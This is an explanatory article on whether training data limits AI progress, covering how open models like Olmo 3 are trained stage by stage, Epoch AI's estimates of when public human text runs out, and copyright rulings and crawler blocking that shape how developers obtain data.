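# Human and synthetic training data as a limit on AI progress

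## What training data is and the ways it can run short

Training data is the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. For the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, most of it is text: web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Developers add much smaller collections that people or other models make for training, such as worked answers, comparisons between answers, and tasks that a program can score. They find or buy some of this material and generate a growing amount with models they already have. Training data that an AI model wrote or transformed is called synthetic data.

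Data is one of the main inputs to AI development, alongside computing power ("compute") and research into better training methods. The stock of human writing is finite and expert work is slow to collect, so researchers have asked for years whether data will limit AI progress. Some of them expect AI systems to take over AI research. A shortage of data might then slow that research, or the systems might be able to generate the data they need.

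Training data is usually measured in tokens. Communications of the ACM describes a token as roughly a short word or word fragment. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about seven and a half million such novels.

### From web pages to a finished model

Few developers publish the data behind their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each dataset used to train a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so they are a good guide to the kinds of data used and the order of the training stages, but a poor guide to how much data a large company uses.

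Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For example, a web page on bicycle repair might contain the sentence "Turn the pedals backwards while you oil the chain." At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token on the page a little more probable. Ordinary web text works as training data without anyone labeling it because the correct next token is already in the text.

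Most of the web is not useful for training. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, up to the end of 2024. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies. After also removing near-copies and repeated boilerplate, the team had 9.7 billion documents, which it sorted by topic and estimated quality. The final selection drew on 3.15 billion of them, or about one in eighty of the original crawl. Web pages supplied 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pre-training mix, academic PDFs nearly 14%, code about 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

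The result is a base model, which is generally not yet suited for specific, practical applications, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A base model continues text, so a user who types in a question may get back a list of similar questions.

Many developers now add a shorter stage at this point, called mid-training, which uses the same next-token exercise on more carefully chosen material. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pre-training amount, and it included synthetic maths problems and worked reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on the team's maths tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The team had chosen the material to improve such skills, so the gain is weak evidence of general ability, but it does show that a small, targeted dataset can greatly improve particular skills after training on a very large, unselective one.

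Post-training refers to the later stages, which make the base model useful. It usually starts with demonstrations, which pair a request with a full answer for the model to imitate. Olmo 3 had about 2.25 million of them. For a programming exercise, the team had an existing open model, QwQ-32B, write up to 16 solutions, and kept the ones that passed tests written by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. For the everyday chat examples, a model wrote the reasoning and replies to requests that real people had typed to chatbots, so neither "human" nor "synthetic" describes these examples very well.

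Preference data comes next. It consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the classic version, described in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), people choose the better answer. A rater might see two explanations of the same tax form and choose the clearer one. A separate reward model learns to predict such choices and then scores new answers automatically. Ettinger and colleagues built the 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model without raters. For each request, they paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and marked the larger model's answer as better on the assumption that it usually would be. Training their model to imitate the larger model's answers at this stage made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the paired answers helped, raising the larger Olmo model's score on a 2025 American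 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The data consists of tasks, each paired with a grader that scores the attempts. This stage of Olmo 3's training used about 105,000 prompts. For maths problems, the grader was a program that compared the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it ran a set of tests, and for open-ended chat, another model gave a score between 0 and 1. The dataset contains no worked solutions because the model writes its own.

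How the scores become a lesson matters for what counts as useful data. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's weight is its own score minus the average of the group:

*weight of an attempt = its score − mean score of all attempts at that task*

Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training pushes the model towards the successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The Olmo team therefore dropped prompts that its smaller model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. Tasks like this become less useful for training as the model improves, which does not happen to web pages in the same way.

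Most Olmo tasks were single questions. Developers now also train models to act over many steps, which requires an RL environment, a setting where the model's actions have effects. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug in it. The model can open files and run commands, and the grader checks whether the failing tests now pass. Another example is a copy of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of such an attempt by a person or a model. Once a person has verified that a trajectory succeeds, developers can use it in training as a demonstration.

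Newer open models are trained in much the same stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training, demonstrations, preference pairs and RL. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes models up to twelve times the size of Olmo's, trained with RL in software sandboxes, with search engines and with simulated users. The stages begin to overlap in this work, because the team introduced trajectories during mid-training instead of saving them for the end. It also generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training alone.

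The stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training data, 3.2 trillion of mid-training data and 37.5 billion of distinct post-training data. The post-training data is about a third of one percent of the other two combined. Counts like these understate RL, because the dataset lists only the prompts and the model produces most of the text. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each.

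### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can refer to several kinds of shortage, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes them in its September 2026 essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, using a division it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means developers need more data of the kinds they already have, such as web pages like the ones in the crawl or coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means the existing examples teach the right skills but at too low a standard. A forum post with a muddled proof and an expert's careful solution to a hard problem both teach mathematics, but the expert's solution teaches it better. Developers can raise quality by paying experts for solutions, writing harder tasks, or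 deleting the muddled posts, as the Olmo filters tried to do.

Training data has a coverage gap when it doesn't contain a skill at all. The essay's example is building a financial model in Excel. Finished spreadsheets are easy to find, but they don't show what the analyst did first, what she checked, or which version she threw away. Another million finished spreadsheets wouldn't fill this gap. Someone has to record how the work is done, and for many jobs nobody ever has.

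These categories overlap. The essay classes harder coding tasks as a matter of quality, but a hard enough task may require a skill that no earlier task needed, which makes it a matter of coverage. How much coverage a developer needs also depends on how well learning transfers between fields. If practice on maths made a model good at procurement, nobody would have to build procurement tasks. Forethought judges that learning from RL still transfers only to a fairly limited extent, and one founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks in particular don't transfer as well as others.

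Whether data is short always depends on the learner's sample efficiency, which is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill. Today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. An apprentice might learn a job from a few months beside one colleague, while a model might need thousands of recorded trajectories. A better training method could make a dataset that was far too small adequate without anyone collecting more data. This is the main reason people who agree about the supply of data can still disagree about whether it matters.

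### When an input limits progress

An input limits progress only when more of it would help, developers can't get more of it quickly, and other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

Olmo 3 describes a case where the supply of tasks was not the limit. After the first release, the team kept training the larger model on the same RL prompts, going from 750 update steps to 2,300. Its competition maths score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, although a measure of chat quality fell by about five points. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of compute, before performance had levelled off. New prompts might also have helped, which the run didn't test, but training on the old ones was still improving results. The imitation result from the same project is a different kind of exception, because answers from the stronger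 model were easy to get in large numbers, but training on more of them made performance worse.

Money can only partly speed up the supply of training data. A company can hire more specialists to write tasks, but one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, while managing them and checking their work is. Some records also accumulate only as fast as the work happens. An accountant who closes a company's books every quarter produces four examples a year, regardless of pay.

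The best-known example of more data making up for a smaller model is DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022. It had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and four times the training data, 1.4 trillion tokens, and according to Communications of the ACM it was 7% more accurate. Developers have since gone much further, and *K2-Horizon* reports training a model of only 3.7 billion parameters on about 22 trillion tokens. Compute is less able to replace good RL tasks. Barber and Denain warn that without diverse, high-quality tasks, much of the extra compute is wasted. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a task of the wrong difficulty gets a weight of zero however many times the model tries it.

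Even an input that meets all these conditions may only slow progress. Forethought gives 2025 as an example. It says that progress was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, which was scarce, but that the overall pace held up because new techniques such as RL made up the difference. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text, and the essay includes no measurement of how much the shortage slowed it.

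Higher cost is an even milder problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices between $200 and $2,000 for a single RL task, and Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each one in training. On those figures, doubling the price of a $1,000 task would raise the combined cost from $3,400 to $4,400, which a large company would notice but which would not stop it. A shortage would stop progress altogether only if no amount of money, time or ingenuity could overcome it, and evidence that something is scarce or expensive is far from enough to show that.

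All of this assumes that people run the research. If AI systems ran it instead, they could presumably also filter web pages, write tasks and check graders, and they might find training methods that need far less data. They could also run into gaps in their knowledge that they can't fill by reasoning alone, such as how a particular factory or tax office actually works. Forethought expects data shortages to slow AI-run research without stopping it. Whether that is right depends on how much of past progress came from better data, how far models can already make good data without people, and how much of what they still lack exists only in people's heads and workplaces.

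## Estimates of how much human text exists and when it runs out

Epoch AI has estimated the supply of human text twice, and the second estimate was about 30 times the first. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the stock of high-quality text at roughly 10 trillion tokens and expected language models to use it up before 2026. In a revision with the same main title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Both estimates cover only text that people wrote and posted publicly, and both measure quantity rather than quality or coverage.

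### Sizing the web

Nobody keeps a register of all web pages, so the revision estimates how many pages are in Google's index. It measures the share of pages in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, that contain each of 100 words, from common to rare, and compares that share with the number of results Google reports for the word. For example, if one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates varied widely between words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind Olmo 3, has 75 billion distinct addresses.

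Google's result counts are an unreliable way to estimate the size of the web. Google's API returns counts about twice as high as those on its search page. The index also hasn't grown over the past decade, although the number of internet users has. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or that Google may hold its index to a fixed size to save money. Their word counts could also be off if the text collection they used has too much English. They calculate that this could make the web about 2.25 times larger than they estimated.

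An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text, so 250 billion pages have about 1.75 quadrillion bytes. At about four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. In an August 2024 article on whether AI scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI gives a similar figure of about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. By the paper's estimate, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. Models can also keep learning from the same text when they train on it several times, which is counted as multiplying the stock by two to five. For example, keeping 20% of 500 trillion tokens leaves 100 trillion, and training on those three times counts as 300 trillion. The headline number therefore includes repeated text, and the number of different tokens of good text might be a third of it.

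### Why the first estimate was so much lower

In 2022, "Will we run out of data?" defined high-quality text by its source. The text had to have passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers, years of editing for Wikipedia, or upvotes for a link on Reddit. The paper examined three well-known training datasets, which were about half web text and half books, papers, code and news. It then estimated how many books, papers and public code repositories exist and scaled up to a full dataset in those proportions. This gave 9 trillion words, a total effectively capped by the supply of books and papers, however much web text there was.

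Two experimental results overturned the earlier estimate. One group of researchers found that carefully filtered web text alone can train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Another found that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these results raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure. Almost all of the increase came from revising how much of the web developers could use, rather than from discovering more text, and that judgment could change again.

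The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the older figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text on the public internet, and describes models as approaching that limit. Meta had already passed it in 2024, when it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The figure is probably so far below Epoch's 300 trillion because it uses a narrower definition of quality.

The 2022 forecast was right about when datasets would grow as large as the stock of high-quality text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of that work, gave median dates in 2024, and Llama 3 reached that size on schedule. Developers didn't run out of data, because they were using web text that the forecast's definition of high quality excluded. The forecast hadn't predicted a halt, either. In a poll, Epoch staff put the chance that a lack of data would significantly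 slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%.

### When demand catches up with supply

Estimating when the stock of text will run out requires projecting how fast datasets will grow. The paper gives equal weight to two projections. One extends the past growth of datasets, and the other starts from the computing power that developers are likely to have.

The second projection uses a standard approximation for the compute needed to train a language model:

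*C = 6ND*

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The experiments behind Chinchilla suggested that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing *N* with *D*/20 and solving for *D* gives

*D = √(20C/6)*

so the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text.

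On the combined projection, the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and 400 trillion tokens, the size to which the stock is projected to grow by then.

Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose by training a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. This costs more than training a larger model to the same ability, but the smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. The projected date moves to 2027 with five times the usual ratio and to 2025 with a hundred times.

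The amount of text a training run needs depends on how many tokens the developer uses per parameter. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that a developer spent that much compute entirely on pre-training. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 41 trillion tokens for a model of 2 trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, it would need about 91 trillion tokens for a model less than half the size. Epoch estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, which multiplies the dataset by about 2.2 each year if the ratio stays fixed.

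| Size of the stock | Years to reach it, 20 tokens per parameter | Years to reach it, 100 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Counting from July 2025, the middle row gives dates around the start of 2028 and the start of 2027, close to Epoch's own. The estimate of the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten, but this moves the date by less than three years because demand grows so quickly. Most objections to how Epoch estimated the size of the web therefore matter less than they first appear to, and less than objections to the assumed growth in demand.

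### What developers have disclosed since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, the largest dataset would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024 to about 110 trillion by spring 2026. The open models from 2025 and 2026 in the previous section used far fewer tokens, from 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 to about 22 trillion for the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model. Their developers have much less compute than the largest companies, so this doesn't refute the trend.

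These models do show how far developers have moved from the Chinchilla ratio. The K2 model had about 6,000 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, in models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those a model uses for any one token) has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the illustration above would start at about 180 trillion tokens and reach 300 trillion in seven months. Frontier developers probably don't overtrain this much, since overtraining is most expensive for the largest models.

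Dataset size is also becoming a poor measure of how much human text a developer has used. The K2 Team's synthetic pre-training tokens, for example, make its dataset larger without using up any of the human text in Epoch's estimate.

Developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish dataset sizes that could be compared with the forecast. OpenAI and Google didn't report them for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from outside estimates of compute and the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters. This estimate can't test the forecast because both assume the same ratio.

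Open developers do better on this point. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Of the 27 releases that came with little more than the model's weights, 23 had adequate information on the size of the data, but only five on how the developer had acquired it. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the overall disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. The audit didn't include closed models, whose developers have the most compute and would reach the limit first.

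### Private text, images and video

Epoch's estimate of the stock leaves out text behind a login. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens. For Facebook, they multiplied three billion users by a post and a few comments a month, which came to about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Because Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, they scaled this up to about 3,000 trillion for the whole closed web. The same method applied to Reddit gives 140 trillion, so the results are rough at best. The messaging estimate also contains a small error, because it converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, while the paper's own rule of 0.8 words per token would give about seven.

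Even taken at face value, private text would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half. According to the paper, developers are unlikely to get much of it anyway. Using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it and invite legal challenges, rival companies control different parts of it, and much of it is probably worse training material than ordinary web pages.

Images and video are harder to assess because there is no obvious way to convert them into an equivalent amount of text. The 2024 paper counted an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens and concluded that including them would make little difference. Epoch's August article, published two months later, used 22 tokens per image but noted that one existing model uses 1,024. With allowances for images, video, audio, repetition and filtering, it estimated that there would be 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion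 effective tokens by 2030. That range is too wide to give much idea of when the data would run out. The estimate also assumes that a model learns about as much from a second of video as from a couple of dozen tokens of text, and the same article describes research on such transfer between media as scarce. If most of what a model learns from video comes from the speech, the right figure would be no more than four or five tokens a second.

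In its 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI still estimates the stock of public human text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. Epoch considers a data bottleneck difficult to rule out but says it "seems surmountable", mainly because developers can now generate useful synthetic data in large quantities.

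### Compute that doesn't go into reading

The calculation above assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining on text. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which needs little human writing. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens in its attempts at human-written tasks totaling tens of millions of tokens.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of the change. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's because it concentrated on scaling up post-training. OpenAI hasn't published either number. Epoch wrote this before GPT-6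 came out and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale post-training.

A one-time shift of this kind would only briefly delay the point when text runs out. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the illustration went to RL, the text needed at 20 tokens per parameter would fall from 41 trillion tokens to 29 trillion. If pre-training then kept growing fivefold a year, the developer would reach 300 trillion tokens only about five months later than without the shift. For a long delay, the share of compute spent on pre-training would have to keep falling, or pre-training would have to stop growing. Epoch's 80% interval begins in 2026, but without figures from the largest developers, outsiders can't tell whether any of them is close.

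### After the last token

Reaching the end of the stock wouldn't stop developers from training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues looked at this with a formula fitted to the Chinchilla experiments:

*L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ*

*L* is the part of a model's prediction error that more parameters or more data can remove, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants. If *D* is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters shrinks the first term towards zero while the second stays the same. The total gain is at most what a hundredfold increase in compute would have achieved with unlimited text, and reaching it takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The paper estimates that this would sustain slowing progress for another three to six years. It describes this as a toy model, which assumes that training methods stay the same for the whole period. That is unlikely.

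Paying people to write more isn't a realistic way to enlarge the stock. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues saw more promise in synthetic data, methods that learn more from less data, and other kinds of data. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, compared the use of human text to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource (Fortune, 2024), but the group concluded that developers would probably overcome the shortage.

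### What a token count leaves out

These estimates give the same weight to every token that passes the quality filter, whether it comes from a proof or a hotel review. Olmo 3's large gains in maths from a small mid-training set show how misleading that can be. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that the right data depends on the skills a developer wants. They say that listing valuable skills and the datasets needed to teach them could reveal important gaps, but Epoch has not made such a list for the 300 trillion tokens.

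The count of remaining text could therefore understate or overstate how much data limits progress. A developer might have 200 trillion tokens of unused web text and still lack coverage of some subjects. If it had trained on all the available text, its models might still be improving quickly at programming, where it can generate tasks and test the answers. In its 2025 report, Epoch expects specialist data to become more valuable as scaling continues, and gives the example of programming languages with little public code, in which models do worse.

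Outsiders can't easily check what the datasets cover either. None of the 27 releases in Islam and Zaman's second group had an adequate breakdown of its training data by subject area, though most gave the number of tokens.

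## What court records, disclosures and crawl studies show about how labs get data

Much of what outsiders know about where developers get their data comes from lawsuits. A company facing a copyright claim has to hand over emails and internal documents, and judges quote some of them in their rulings. These records are good evidence of what a company copied and what it paid, but poor evidence of how much a source improved a model, even when the company measured the improvement.

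Developers get existing data mainly by crawling websites, buying and scanning printed books, downloading from pirate libraries, licensing data from its owners, and keeping their users' conversations. Some also train on the outputs of a competitor's model, with or without permission.

### How Anthropic got its books

The most detailed public account concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Three authors sued the company in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic built its library. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another,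 the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later became concerned about the legal risk. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He emailed a few major publishers about licences, then let the talks lapse. Licences were probably available, since Alsup noted that another large technology company soon reached such a deal with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead bought printed books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, so each probably cost no more than tens of dollars.

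Engineers then chose subsets of the library for each model's training mix and compared the results of using more, fewer and different books. Two of these mixes each contained only a fraction of the scanned books, and Anthropic kept books it had decided not to train on. This suggests that the company had more books than it wanted to use, and that its engineers worked mainly on choosing among them.

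Those comparisons would show how much value books add to a model, but Alsup didn't report their results. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into various data mixes, then withdrew it in April 2025. Alsup held the resulting gaps in the record against the company, which helped the authors' case.

Alsup wrote that Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective route to a world-class model. He added that it could have managed without them by paying staff writers, having engineers improve weaker examples, and spending more on computation. This is weaker evidence that books were replaceable than it seems, because Anthropic was asking to win without a trial. Alsup therefore had to read disputed evidence in favour of the authors suing it, and it suited them to argue that the company hadn't needed their books.

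At about 130,000 tokens a book, seven million copies hold roughly 0.9 trillion tokens, or about 6% of the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. Many of the copies were duplicates, so the amount of distinct text was smaller. Anthropic valued books for their quality, and its aim, according to one internal document, was "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of".

### What the ruling allowed and what the settlement cost

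American law allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

Alsup judged each use of the books separately. He found that training a model was fair use and compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he wrote that the case would have been different if they had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but on the narrower ground that each digital copy replaced a paper one and Anthropic didn't pass it on to anyone. He refused to excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had put in a permanent library, even though it used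 some for training.

The ruling therefore left developers a cheap and lawful way to get most published books. Anthropic settled the claims over how it had acquired its earlier copies for $1.5 billion. A second judge approved the deal on 20 July 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, which gives about $3,000 for each before costs and legal fees, or four times the statutory minimum of $750. By mid-April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. According to the notice sent to authors, damages at trial could have reached $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the whole list.

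The $3,000 settles claims over past copying, so it is not the market price of a book for training. The owners kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The list includes only books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration, so it has about one work for every fifteen copies that Anthropic downloaded. The settlement comes to a little over $200 per downloaded copy.

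Still, the law could greatly affect the cost of data, as the gap between the price of a used book and a $3,000 payment shows. Fifteen trillion tokens is the length of about 115 million such books, which would cost roughly $350 billion at $3,000 each. Nobody would pay that for ordinary web pages, but a rule that required even a hundredth of it would make text a major expense for a large company and unaffordable for most small ones.

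### The cases against OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in New York is hearing a larger set of claims, brought by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked him to decide central questions without a trial.

The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI downloaded millions of books without paying, some of them from LibGen. This is one side's account, and the public version is redacted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about deleting LibGen data. The magistrate judge thought the messages could help show willful infringement. It is therefore fairly clear that OpenAI held and deleted LibGen data, but the number of books and their role in training remain in dispute.

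The news publishers say OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. OpenAI counts 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. Both counts could be right, because the publishers are counting articles used to train the models and OpenAI is counting copies in the models' output. Even at 1,000 words each, the articles would hold only about 14 billion tokens, or a thousandth of Llama 3's training data. Losing them would hardly change how much text OpenAI has available, but it might reduce coverage of particular events and places more noticeably, which neither count measures.

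Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes a post in which OpenAI quoted its supporters in the case, from library associations to the US government. The post omitted the Wikimedia Foundation, which took a position between the two sides. The foundation considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Such a ruling would let developers keep using their training data but make live search more expensive. Stein had not ruled by the start of November 2026.

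### Whether a substitute was available

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence in the first American appellate decision on fair use in AI training. ROSS had built a search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. It trained the search engine mainly on roughly 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the judges found harm to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market in headnotes as training data.

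ROSS could have trained on the court opinions themselves, which are free. The appeals court counted this against ROSS, writing that "ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*). Alsup had accepted that Anthropic could have used other books, or none, but still found its copying reasonable because a language model needs so much text. The two rulings don't directly conflict, since ROSS's tool couldn't write new text and the appeals court left generative models out of its ruling.

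Both sides in a copyright case have reason to exaggerate when they argue about whether one kind of data can replace another, so their filings are less reliable as evidence of data shortages. A developer helps its defence by arguing that nothing else would have worked as well, while a copyright owner benefits from arguing that there were plenty of alternatives.

Courts also disagree about whether lost licensing income counts as harm. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors over its Llama models. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he warned that a flood of AI-written books could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case. But he rejected the argument that Meta had cost the authors licensing income, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary produced by The Rio Times's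 automated newsroom. The Third Circuit counted that kind of loss as harm. If other courts follow it, each licence a developer signs will help prove that a market exists and make copying without a licence harder to defend.

Courts elsewhere have moved slowly. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI while the case continues, but it rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because the training took place on foreign servers, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). In December a US appeals court revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet. They accuse OpenAI of removing titles and authors' names from articles before training on them and, according to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, want the company to remove copyrighted material from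 its training sets. None of these rulings has forced the developer of a general language model to stop training on text it already has.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

A website's owner can object to a crawler without going to court, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may read which pages. The file is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Owners can also forbid copying in their terms of service or use software that blocks known crawlers.

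*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 websites that appear in well-known training datasets. It found that within a year, site owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Among the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of the collection. These figures are now dated, and they record what owners asked for, which may differ from what crawlers did.

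Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. It also started a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for each page. The block works at the network level, so crawlers that Cloudflare recognises can't ignore it, but it doesn't affect copies that developers or public archives have already made.

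Even large restrictions would have a limited effect on when text runs out. If training sets keep growing 2.2-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a developer that lost access to 5% of the stock would run out less than a month sooner, and one that lost 45% would run out about nine months sooner. The loss of quality could be more serious, since Longpre and colleagues found robots.txt restrictions concentrated among the best-maintained sites. Measuring that loss would require training one model with those sites and another without them.

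### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider must list the large public datasets it used and state whether it licensed data, used customers' data or generated synthetic data. If it crawled the web itself, it must also name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took, with a lower requirement for small companies.

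Developers filling in the template give the size of their text data only in broad ranges, and the top range covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. A developer with 15 trillion tokens would report the same range as one that had used all 300 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate. The summaries can therefore show where the text came from, but not how close the largest developers are to running out.

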